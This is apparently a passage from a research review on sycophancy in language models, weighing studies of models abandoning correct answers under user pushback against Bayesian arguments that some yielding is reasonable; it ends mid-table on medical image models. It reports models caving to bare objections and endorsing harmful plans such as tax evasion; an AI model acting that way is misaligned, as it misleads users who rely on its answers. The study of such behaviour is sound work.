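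The benefit of tuning also depends on model size. De Marez and colleagues matched 23 tuned models with their base versions and compared each model's flip rate under the pressure that affected it most. The tuned version flipped less often in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning gave no reliable protection. Tuning typically lowered the worst flip rate by about 9 percentage points where it helped and raised it by about 42 where it hurt.

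The smallest models fit the pressure view best. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, tuning widened the margin only modestly and appeared to make the models more sensitive to pressure, even after rescaling. Larger tuned models had wider margins and somewhat smaller pushes. Anagnostidis and Bulian found the opposite in Llama 2, where the largest version followed advice most often, so greater size does not reduce caving in every model family.

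De Marez and colleagues put the pressure in the same message as the question. Their results therefore show how a user's opinion affects the model's choice of answer, but not what happens when a user disputes an answer the model has already given.

### Firm answers in conversation

Yao and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions that each model got right and sorted them into five equal groups by how far the right answer led a particular wrong one. They then had the user say "I think the answer is" followed by that wrong option, either before the question or in reply to the model's answer.

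When the sentence came before the question, tuned models adopted the wrong option on 12% to 52% of the questions, but on only a few percent of the fifth where their answers were firmest. When it came as a reply, they adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions, and firmness made little difference for most models. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage of tuning. The released versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of theirs, and Tülu 3, also built on Llama 3.1, gave up between a third and three-quarters, depending on the stage.

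The best evidence for the pressure view comes from comparing firmly and loosely held answers directly. Yao and colleagues argue that a model is complying rather than weighing evidence if it changes its answer equally often however firmly it held it. But a model that does weigh the user's pressure against how firmly it holds an answer would show the same pattern if the pressure were strong enough to flip nearly every answer. The distinction matters little in practice for these models, because holding their answers more firmly, within the observed range, would hardly have stopped them from caving.

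Qwen2.5 was an exception. Its tuned version gave up almost all of the answers it was least certain of, but only about a quarter of those it was most certain of. It kept those most certain answers more often than its base version did. So tuning doesn't necessarily make a model give in regardless of how certain it is, though Yao and colleagues can't say which part of Qwen's training made the difference.

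Models were also more likely to keep answers they were more certain of when the user objected without naming another answer. Tuned models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers, and between 6% and 52% of their most certain. Base models gave up no more than 20% in nearly every group, and almost none in the most certain group. Tuning therefore seems to have added a tendency to cave to a bare objection, but the tendency was still stronger where the model was less sure.

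The results for named alternatives look hard to reconcile with MUSE, where the user also proposes another option but models gave up answers they were certain of less often than answers they were uncertain of. The pushback may explain part of the difference, since the user in MUSE's main runs only asks the model to consider the option. The models differ too. Yao and colleagues' main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter and no reasoning, whereas most of the models in MUSE were several times larger.

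Research on models' internal activity supports the idea that a user's opinion can override knowledge the model still has. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion. They ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If copying a part restored the right answer, the activity it replaced must have helped cause the mistake.

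In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to affect the result at around the 12th layer, but the model settled on an answer only from about the 17th. A few attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, transmitted the opinion. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement but hardly changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads.

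The same heads carried the opinion when the user proposed a different answer after the model had given its own. When the user only objected, other heads suppressed the original answer. That fits Yao and colleagues' finding that models respond differently to the two kinds of pushback. However, Chen and colleagues chose questions on which the model had already given way, so they can't say how often firm answers survive. Switching off the opinion would also restore an answer whether the model had preferred it by a narrow or a wide margin.

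### How certain the certain answers are

SycoLens gives another way to judge how much models cave without visible doubt. Huang and Zhang calculated the share of each model's total movement that came from moral accounts on which all 21 of its initial verdicts agreed. For the three models that a confident user moved most, that share was 60.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, 59.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 53.1% for GPT-5 mini.

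These shares are high mainly because the models were certain about most of the accounts. Sonnet 5 moved much further on accounts near its boundary, but its figures imply that it was certain about roughly 210 of the 240. In a test with more difficult cases, the share from accounts the model was certain about would be smaller even if the model behaved the same way. The shares therefore show that doubt isn't necessary for caving, but not whether doubt or pressure is the more important cause.

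Someone who favours the ignorance view can reply that even when all 21 verdicts on an account agree, the chance of the other verdict could still be as high as 13%. But at a 13% chance, all 21 would agree only about 5% of the time, so there should be about 18 such accounts outside the certain group for every one in it. Sonnet 5 had only about 30 accounts outside the group, so it probably had no more than one or two such accounts in the certain group.

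Smaller doubts are easier to miss. If a model has a 3% chance of giving the other verdict on an account, all 21 verdicts will still agree about half the time, so there could be about as many accounts with hidden doubts of this size as the 30 or so where doubt is visible. On accounts where all 21 verdicts agreed, Sonnet 5 moved by 17.5 points, equivalent to about 37 accounts changing every time. Hidden doubts of 3% or more are unlikely to explain all of that movement, even if every account with such a doubt changed every time. Doubts of around 1% could be common enough to explain it, but the model would then be giving up verdicts it favoured by about 99 to 1.

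MUSE used larger samples, so a model's doubt was less likely to go undetected. Models still abandoned many of the diagnoses they were certain of, but without a matched control, some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the suggestion.

### Where the tendency comes from

MUSE can't show whether tuning causes caving, because it doesn't compare any of its models with the base version. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through training, using 741 saved versions from early pretraining to release. For each moral account, they wrote the model's first verdict themselves, ran the account once with each possible verdict, and had the user disagree each time. They then subtracted the verdict changes that followed a neutral remark.

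Most of the models already tended to yield before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. Post-training then changed the flip rate by a median of 11 percentage points, upward in some models and downward in others. The tendency to yield grew at different stages in different models. In OLMo-3 7B, the increase in flips caused by an opposing opinion grew from 24 to 59 points soon after the developers added text containing instructions to the pretraining data. In Apertus 8B, it grew from 10 to 27 points when the developers fine-tuned the model on example conversations, before any training on preferences.

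These results are evidence against the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy. They also seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models rarely give up an answer after a bare objection. One likely reason is that Yao and colleagues let each model choose its own answer and counted only the correct ones, while Huang and Cai gave each model both verdicts in turn. If a model preferred one verdict on an account, it was also given the other, which it may have abandoned under little pressure.

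Huang and Cai also compared assistants that different developers had built from the same base model. In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. User disagreement raised Hermes 3's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised that of Meta's own assistant only from 49% to 60%. Both come from the 8-billion-parameter base of Llama 3.1, so gaps in their shared pretraining cannot explain the difference.

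The difference went well beyond one account. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of accounts on which pressure changed the verdict most. The list for a late training stage of the same model included 90% of these accounts, while the list for another assistant built from the same base included only 50%. Huang and Cai found the same general pattern on a set of factual claims.

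But the answers a model gave without pressure predicted well where it would yield. They explained a median of 71% of the variation in how far pressure moved a model between moral accounts, and 45% between factual claims. Some of the remaining variation depends on how each assistant was trained after pretraining, so two assistants with the same knowledge of medicine could cave on different medical questions.

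## The view that yielding when unsure is often reasonable

Models tend to yield most on the answers they are least sure of, and this could be sensible reasoning. A doctor torn between two diagnoses should lean towards the one a competent colleague favours, and a language model may be doing the same.

On this view, a user's disagreement is evidence. A user who knows something about the subject will object more often when the model is wrong than when it is right, so an objection should lower the model's confidence at least a little. The same objection should also be more likely to change the model's answer if the model was unsure to begin with. If both claims are true, caving more often when unsure is not in itself sycophancy.

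Many tests of caving use a script that objects to every answer, so an objection is not evidence that the model's answer is wrong. But the model usually can't tell that the objections are scripted. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer turned out to be correct. By that standard, switching from a right answer to a wrong one can be reasonable, and dropping a well-supported answer because of a user's guess can be unreasonable even if the guess happens to be right.

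### How far a disagreement should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable change. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and has confidence c in its choice. An adviser who is right with probability a then picks the other answer. If the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model's confidence in its first choice should become

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

Suppose a model with confidence 0.7 disagrees with an adviser who is right 60% of the time. The probability that the model is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The model's confidence should fall to 0.28 / 0.46, or about 0.61, so it should keep its answer. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.24, and the model's confidence should fall to about 0.37, so it should switch. In general, the model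 should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

The same calculation can be put in terms of margins and pushes. In natural logarithms, a confidence of 0.7 is a margin of 0.85. An adviser who is right 60% of the time should push the model by 0.41, and one who is right 80% of the time by 1.39. The size of the push doesn't depend on the margin, so an ideal reasoner flips only when its margin is smaller than the push. But a model that gave every adviser twice the proper weight would also flip more often when unsure. A caving rate that rises with uncertainty therefore can't show whether a model is reasoning well, because that depends on whether the push is the right size for the evidence.

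The rule also often calls for keeping the same answer with less confidence, which a flip rate doesn't measure. A model whose confidence in its diagnosis fell from 0.7 to 0.61 could keep that diagnosis and suggest checking the other one. Many experiments don't allow that reply because they accept only a single choice.

A specific suggestion can be stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers. An adviser who is right half the time gives no useful evidence when there are two options. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same adviser picks any given wrong option one time in six. A suggestion then triples the odds of the suggested option against each of the others. A diagnosis may have dozens of candidates, so a moderately accurate physician who names one provides evidence for it. That evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because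 physicians' mistakes cluster on plausible alternatives.

### Advisers with a known accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues compared models with this ideal in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025 preprint; a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). In the preprint's main task, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match its actual accuracy as closely as possible.

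In a second turn, the researchers showed the model an answer from a fictional adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Because they invented the adviser, they could make it agree or disagree on any question, or blank out its answer. They also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the first answer let them study how the model weighs advice when that answer can't influence it, which is hard to do with people because they remember their answers.

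Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice far too much weight when its first answer was hidden. The table compares the confidence level below which it switched answers more than half the time with the level below which an ideal reasoner would switch.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

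Gemma usually followed an adviser who was right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss on these questions, unless its own confidence was above 0.77. Gemma's switching rate dropped steeply around each threshold, as an ideal reasoner's would, but the ideal reasoner's rate would drop at a lower confidence.

Some of these answers would have changed without advice. The reported averages imply that Gemma changed about 12% of its hidden answers when the adviser's answer was blank, compared with 85% when the adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma's changes in confidence with those Bayes' rule would produce. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. They take this as evidence against simple sycophancy, which they would expect to make the model overreact to both kinds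 of advice.

Showing Gemma its first answer produced the opposite bias, towards keeping that answer. It never changed its answer without advice, and it switched on only 39% of questions when the adviser disagreed. Seeing its answer also made it overconfident, by about 0.21 on average when there was no advice. The tendency to keep the answer disappeared in a separate experiment where the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, so Gemma seems to have favoured the answer because it was its own.

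After subtracting the confidence boost Gemma got from seeing its own answer, the researchers still found that opposing advice had twice the effect it should have. But the two biases roughly cancelled when Gemma could see its answer and an adviser disagreed, leaving it slightly too confident in its first choice, by about 0.09 on average. A model in an ordinary conversation can see its earlier answer, so the thresholds in the table probably exaggerate how unreasonably Gemma would cave there. The 0.09 is an average, so Gemma could still have yielded too easily in some cases and held on too long in others.

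GPT-4o showed both biases. o1-preview also stuck to its answer more when that answer was visible, though the researchers could not measure its confidence. A statistical model fitted to Gemma's answers on trivia questions also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems, so the pattern isn't limited to questions about city latitudes. But all of these tasks were multiple choice, and the adviser was a machine with a stated track record. A patient who disputes a diagnosis has no stated track record, and may offer new symptoms or an argument instead.

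### When the adviser is the user

Users sometimes say how sure they are, and models should give less weight to suggestions from doubtful users. Two models tested in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) gave them only slightly less. The study had simulated users suggest wrong answers, in some cases adding that they were about 20% or 80% sure. On difficult questions in reasoning and academic subjects, a wrong suggestion reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B by 20.3 percentage points when the user was confident and by 17.5 when the user was doubtful. For Mixtral 8x22B, the reductions were 8.8 and 6.7 points.

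The researchers also asked models to forecast how conversations would end, such as whether a negotiation would reach a deal. There were only two possible outcomes, so a user who suggests one and is 20% sure of it is, taken literally, 80% sure of the other. Such suggestions still reduced the accuracy of the four models by 17 to 48 points, almost as much as confident ones did. A model might reasonably read "20% sure" as a tentative guess, but that is still weak evidence. These are older models, and the newer mix that De Marez and colleagues tested distinguished much more sharply between very unsure and very sure users.

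*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate models' response to evidence from their deference to the user. Models estimated the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, then with the opinion of a named third party, then with the same opinion stated by the user. The tasks covered conversation forecasts, moral judgements and what different cultures find acceptable. The paper counts it as sycophancy if the estimate shifts more for the user's opinion than for the third party's.

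GPT-4o-mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 moved towards the user's opinion by fairly similar amounts, 0.40 and 0.55 in log odds, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 60% and 63%. But GPT-4o-mini also moved by 0.32 when a third party held the opinion, so most of its shift was a response to the opinion itself rather than to who held it. Llama moved slightly away from the third party's opinion, so its whole shift depended on the opinion being the user's. If the user knows no more than the third party, similar total shifts can therefore be mostly reasonable in one model and mostly sycophantic in another. That assumption is fair for these tasks, but not when a patient describes their own symptoms.

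BASIL's other measure checks a model's estimates against Bayes' rule. The model gives its initial probability for an outcome, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. Atwell and colleagues use these numbers to calculate what its final estimate should be. They found that a user's opinion increased the error where the model had overreacted to the evidence, and mostly reduced it where the model had underreacted. The increase follows from the arithmetic, because an estimate that is already too high gets worse if the user pushes it higher.

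This calculation also gives the user's opinion no weight of its own, so it counts movement towards an informed user as an error unless it happens to offset another error. That conflicts with the premise that disagreement is evidence. The stated probabilities are also an unreliable starting point. Even when the user gave no opinion, they typically differed by 20 to 45 percentage points from the values implied by the models' own numbers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, while log probabilities better indicate whether the answer is right.

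Newer models seem to take account of where a claim comes from. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on academic questions the models had answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. Claims from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, changed far more answers than claims from the user. Among sources, those with a higher stated accuracy changed more answers. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

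These models also followed the user about as often when the prompt said that only a private grader would see their reply. If caving were meant to please the user, it should have been less common in that case. This is good evidence that caving partly involves treating a claim as information. But the user still had more influence than a neutral third party who made the same unsupported claim. A model can also rank its sources correctly while giving all of them too much weight.

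### Checking the answer again

A model that can redo the work doesn't have to decide how far to trust the user. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated when a user objected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work.

When a fairly confident user asserted the opposite answer, Sonnet changed its answer 32 percentage points more often than in the matched control. Replies that recalculated, defined as showing at least three intermediate values, accounted for nearly 30 of those points. Under most of the civil pushbacks, 85% to 94% of Sonnet's replies with visible work ended on the correct side. The objection gave Sonnet a useful reason to check its answer, even though the user didn't say where the mistake might be.

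Haiku changed its answers about 64 percentage points more often than in the control, and replies without visible work accounted for 51 of those points. When it showed no work under this pushback, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Haiku's changes created more errors than they corrected, whereas a reasonable response to a doubtful answer should do the opposite.

Written reasoning doesn't always help a model correct itself. On a small set of these problems, the researchers replaced Sonnet's answer with a correct step-by-step derivation, and Sonnet kept the right answer under pressure more often than when the result was stated alone. But a derivation with a mistake in it also made Sonnet more likely to keep the wrong answer. Sonnet still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of its replies to two kinds of dispute, while abandoning the correct one in only 6% and 4%. The effect of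 including a derivation was no longer clear when the researchers repeated the test on new problems.

A model can check a drug dose or a tax bill by recalculating it. Recalculating helps less with a rare drug interaction, because a model that never learned the fact can't work it out by going over the question again. It has to either look the fact up or decide how much to trust the user.

### Training models to resist can make them stubborn

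If models cave partly because they use new information, training them not to cave could also make them ignore good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, the next message included a note with evidence for the right answer. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing the evidence.

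The researchers then trained the models on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure. This reduced unsupported caving in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the models also got worse on at least one measure of using evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 caved 33 points less often, but it also used the evidence to correct errors 54 points less often. Some of the other losses were only a few points.

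Training models both to resist pressure and to use evidence reduced the problem without removing it. The two skills don't always trade off. On PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure people and works, training Llama 3.1 only to resist pressure reduced its caving by 42 points and made it about 10 points better at using evidence. Qwen3-8B had some of the right balance before training, giving up only 17% of its right answers under pressure and correcting 54% of its wrong ones after seeing evidence.

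Steadiness in the newest models may have a similar drawback. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user and by a credible source. In half the cases, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the credible source's, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 never changed its answer for a user in the moral experiment, and it may be steady partly because it seldom changes its answer for anyone.

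Another kind of training aims to teach models how to weigh opinions. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama 3.2 model on whichever of its own estimates best followed Bayes' rule. The model still moved towards opinions afterwards, but it treated the user and a third party more alike. The user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log odds, while the third party's influence rose from about zero to 0.66.

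### Physicians, patients and claimed titles

In a specialist field, how much a model should yield depends on who is objecting. A physician's disagreement about a diagnosis reflects training and experience, and possibly an examination of the patient. A patient's guess at the name of a disease usually carries much less information. But a patient who says the pain began before the injury, or they have already tried the drug, is the better source on that point. A model should therefore distinguish a patient's observations from their conclusions.

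Guo and colleagues attributed suggestions to physicians and economists and found that models respond to such claims of expertise. But anyone can type "I'm a doctor", and a chatbot often has no way to check. Suppose that in a choice between two diagnoses, a real physician would be right 80% of the time and someone falsely claiming the title would be right 50% of the time. If the model thinks the claim has an even chance of being true, it should expect the user to be right 65% of the time. A model that is 70% confident in its own diagnosis should then keep it, although it should switch for a physician it could verify. With these numbers, it should switch only if it thinks the claim is more than two-thirds likely to be true.

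A user's explanation can be more useful than their professional title because the model can judge the explanation directly. Yet models may discount explanations from users. When Ma and colleagues presented the same evidence as the user's opinion rather than as a reference note, models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer errors on average. Some caution is fair if the facts offered are hard to check, but models could then give too little weight to a physician's sound reasons and too much to a physician's title.

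How often a model should change its answer when users in a field disagree therefore depends on who those users are as well as on what the model knows. A model that advises hospital physicians on hard cases should change its answer more often than one that responds to patients' guesses about the same cases. Counting every change as a failure would penalise the first model for accepting corrections from physicians, who often know more than it does.

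### How much caving the argument excuses

A model can reasonably change its answers more often when it is less sure, as even an ideal reasoner would. But this justifies much less of the caving itself when a user offers only an opinion. If an anonymous user would be right 60% of the time in a choice between two answers, a model has reason to switch only when its confidence is below 0.6. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched at any confidence up to 0.92, so switching was unjustified over most of that range. When Gemma could see its first answer, the excess switching disappeared on average because a second bias offset the first.

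Yielding can be reasonable even on questions where a model gives the same answer every time, because a consistent answer isn't necessarily likely to be right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. If a model is right on only 60% of the hard medical questions it answers the same way every time, it should still yield to a physician who is right 80% of the time. A model may therefore need to give its own consistency less weight on specialist questions than elsewhere.

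This view justifies little of the caving in MUSE's main runs, because the user never claimed that the new option was right. It justifies even less of the caving to the disease that Manoranjan and colleagues invented, because a model should give a disease that appears nowhere in medicine almost no chance of being the correct diagnosis, however unsure it is about the real candidates.

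## Whether thin training data makes models less certain and more yielding

Models cave more often on questions they know poorly, but this makes them cave more in specialist fields only if those fields contain more such questions. The usual argument is that specialist subjects are rare in training text, and rarity does make individual facts harder to learn. But specialist fields also contain many facts that appear often in that text, and a model that hasn't learned a fact may still give the same wrong answer every time.

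### Rare facts are harder to learn

Researchers call facts that appear in few documents long-tail knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how well models learn such facts. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

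The number of training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer strongly predicted accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% correctly when there were roughly 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts are rough, since about 40% of the documents checked by hand had no relevant information.

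Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that those questions were not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but little on questions that had few, because both versions did poorly on those. This is good evidence that models need repeated exposure to learn a fact.

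These models are several generations old, but language models still seem to have trouble with rare facts. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that finds a relevant document in a model's training data and adds it to the prompt. Adding the document substantially improved accuracy on questions that had only a few related documents in the training data. The models had presumably trained on text about these facts without learning to recall them reliably.

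However, a model that is wrong more often isn't necessarily less sure. Kandpal and colleagues took one answer to each question, with the model choosing the most probable token at every step. Their results therefore can't show whether the models were unsure about rare facts or confidently wrong about them.

### Specialist fields contain common facts too

Some questions that require professional training are about things that thousands of documents cover. Textbooks, journals and health websites describe the standard treatment for high blood pressure, so a model may answer questions about it more accurately than questions about the history of a small town. A city's planning rules, a disease with a few dozen reported cases and a little-used software library probably appear in far less text. These are only illustrations. To show that specialist questions depend on rarer facts, researchers would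 have to count the relevant documents for each question, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia.

MUSE, the experiment by Guo and colleagues, gives some idea of how models' certainty varies between fields. The models were most often uncertain about business and least often about economics, with medical diagnosis and treatment in between. GPT-5.4, for example, was uncertain on nearly half of the business questions and about a tenth of the economics questions.

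Their switch rates give a way to check these figures. A model's overall rate is an average of its rates on certain and uncertain questions, so the share of uncertain questions must be

u = (overall rate − certain rate) / (uncertain rate − certain rate)

For GPT-5.4 on business, this is (20.4 − 13.9) / (29.9 − 13.9), or about 41%, somewhat less than "nearly half". The table gives this estimate for five of the seven models. It omits Granite and Olmo because their two rates were too close on at least one subject for the calculation to work.

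| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 46% | 50% | 23% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 19% | 18% | 7% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 11% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 26% | 10% | 41% |

Economics has the lowest share in every row, but business doesn't always have the highest. Llama was uncertain slightly more often about medicine than about business, and Qwen was about equally uncertain about business and both medical subjects. The model also matters more than the subject. Mistral was uncertain about economics more often than Gemma, Qwen or Llama was about any subject.

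Differences in training data probably can't explain all of this. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections of training text, and the rankings were very similar, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. If developers still use text with similar coverage, scarcity should make roughly the same subjects difficult for every model. Current training sets may differ more than those five, so this is only a weak argument.

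Guo and colleagues attribute the order to both how well the training data covers each subject and how hard the questions are. Difficulty seems especially likely to matter for business, where the questions include accounting and financial decisions. The models had to answer with a single letter, without showing any work. A model could have learned how to value a bond and still get different results on repeated tries when it had to do so in one step. That inconsistency would count as epistemic uncertainty, but training on more text about bonds might not reduce it much.

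It also seems unlikely that the training data contains much less about business than about economics. Both sets come from the same benchmark, so a difference between benchmarks can't explain the gap either. MUSE therefore shows that uncertainty varies a lot between subjects, but not that it is highest in the subjects with the least training data.

### Certain answers without knowledge

A model that lacks a fact can still settle on one answer. Suppose most drugs in a class are safe to take with alcohol and one is not. A model that has learned the general pattern but not the exception may call the unsafe drug safe every time. Hexiang Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. Answer entropy can't distinguish them from facts the model knows.

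The shares in the table suggest that such errors are common in MUSE. Gemma was uncertain on only about 8% of the expert-level diagnosis questions, compared with about a third for GPT-5.4, a frontier model that presumably has more medical knowledge. Gemma also answered each question twice as many times, so its answers had more chances to differ. The most likely explanation is that Gemma was consistently wrong on many of the questions where it was counted as certain. Guo and colleagues did not sort answers by whether they were right, so their results can't show how many.

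A model can give the same wrong answer every time, which weakens any study that uses agreement between answers to measure what a model knows. Guo and colleagues, for example, treat all switching on questions the model answers consistently as pure sycophancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions consistently, 70 of them correctly and 30 wrongly, and that it gives up 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then switches on 7 + 9 = 16 questions. If it had given up the wrong answers only as often as the right ones, it would have switched on 10. The other 6 switches reflect missing knowledge that the entropy measure doesn't detect.

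But a model could also hold to its consistent errors as firmly as to its correct answers. Yao and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models firmer about both wrong and right answers. If thin training data produces such firmly held errors, a specialist might have little success correcting the model, and a low caving rate in that field would be a bad sign. Whether scarce data makes models cave therefore depends on whether it leaves them unsure or confidently wrong, which could vary by field.

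### Languages with little training text

A direct test would be to count the training documents relevant to each question and then dispute the model's answers to the same questions. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents and Guo and colleagues disputed answers, but neither study did both. Research on different languages gives a less direct test, because some languages have far less training text than others.

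*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 languages. The researchers classed 19 as high-resource, including Spanish and Chinese, and 14 as low-resource, including Hindi and Tamil. They called the other five, including Khmer and Lao, zero-shot, meaning almost absent from the data developers use to train models to follow instructions. They machine-translated prompts on 33 topics into each language, and two fluent speakers per language checked the translations.

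Each prompt states an opinion and invites the model to agree. In one, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and suggests that taxation is theft. The researchers wrote one reply that agrees and one that refuses or disagrees, then calculated how probable the model found each:

S = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

where tᵢ is the i-th of the reply's N tokens. Dividing by N stops longer replies from scoring lower just because they are longer. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply has the higher score.

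| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were more sycophantic in zero-shot languages than in high-resource ones, by 11 to 36 percentage points. Gemma and Sarvam-M were about as sycophantic in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those low-resource languages, many of which are Indian. This fits the idea that scarce data makes models more sycophantic, since the gap nearly disappeared where developers had covered the languages better.

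However, the rates may rise simply because the models understand the language poorly. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, and most of the increases in the table bring a low rate closer to 50%. Random choice can't explain why several models went above 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But in the tax example, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's wording than the refusal does, and a model with little knowledge of a language might favour familiar words without deferring to the user.

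Shah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tokenisation, the step that splits text into the pieces a model processes. Tokenisers divide words in some languages into many small fragments, which may make it harder for the model to recognise a request it has learned to refuse. They measured this fragmentation as the average number of tokens per word, and report that it correlates strongly with sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. Gemma and Sarvam-M have tokenisers that handle Indian scripts efficiently, which could explain why those models did well in the low-resource languages.

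This evidence doesn't establish causation, though the researchers call it causal. Gemma and Sarvam-M have both better tokenisers and more relevant training data, so comparing them with other models can't separate their effects. The measure also counts any text between spaces as one word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words, so the measure may count a whole phrase as one word and exaggerate how finely the tokeniser splits words.

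A regression that predicts each language's sycophancy rate has a similar weakness. The amount of resources alone explained 32% to 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model, and adding language family and script raised this to between 61% and 91%. But 13 of the 18 scripts are each used by only one of the 38 languages. The regression can fit those 13 languages exactly, so the explained share would rise considerably even if script had no effect.

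The study also provides little evidence about specialist fields, because a model answering a legal question in English has no trouble with the language, whatever it knows about the law. The prompts asked the models to agree with opinions, and the models had given no earlier answer to abandon. At most, the results show that scarce data can weaken behaviour developers have trained into a model, such as refusing to endorse a harmful plan. They don't show that models drop an answer because they don't know a fact.

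### Medical training and medical images

If scarce data made models cave in medicine, extra medical training should make them cave less. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the reverse in *EchoBench*. They tested 24 models that read both images and text, four of them specialised in medicine, on 2,122 diagnostic images. Each question offered two to five possible diagnoses. In the test prompts, a patient, medical student or physician supported a wrong diagnosis, for instance by citing 15 years of experience in radiology.

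Yuan and colleagues report that most of the four medical models followed the user more than 95% of the time, but their figures show this for only two. The table compares the medical models with LLaVA 1.5, a general model from the family LLaVA-Med is built on, and with the average of all 12 general open models.

| Model | Accuracy with no suggestion | Chose the user's wrong answer | Changed its answer |
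|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 33% | 99% | 71% |
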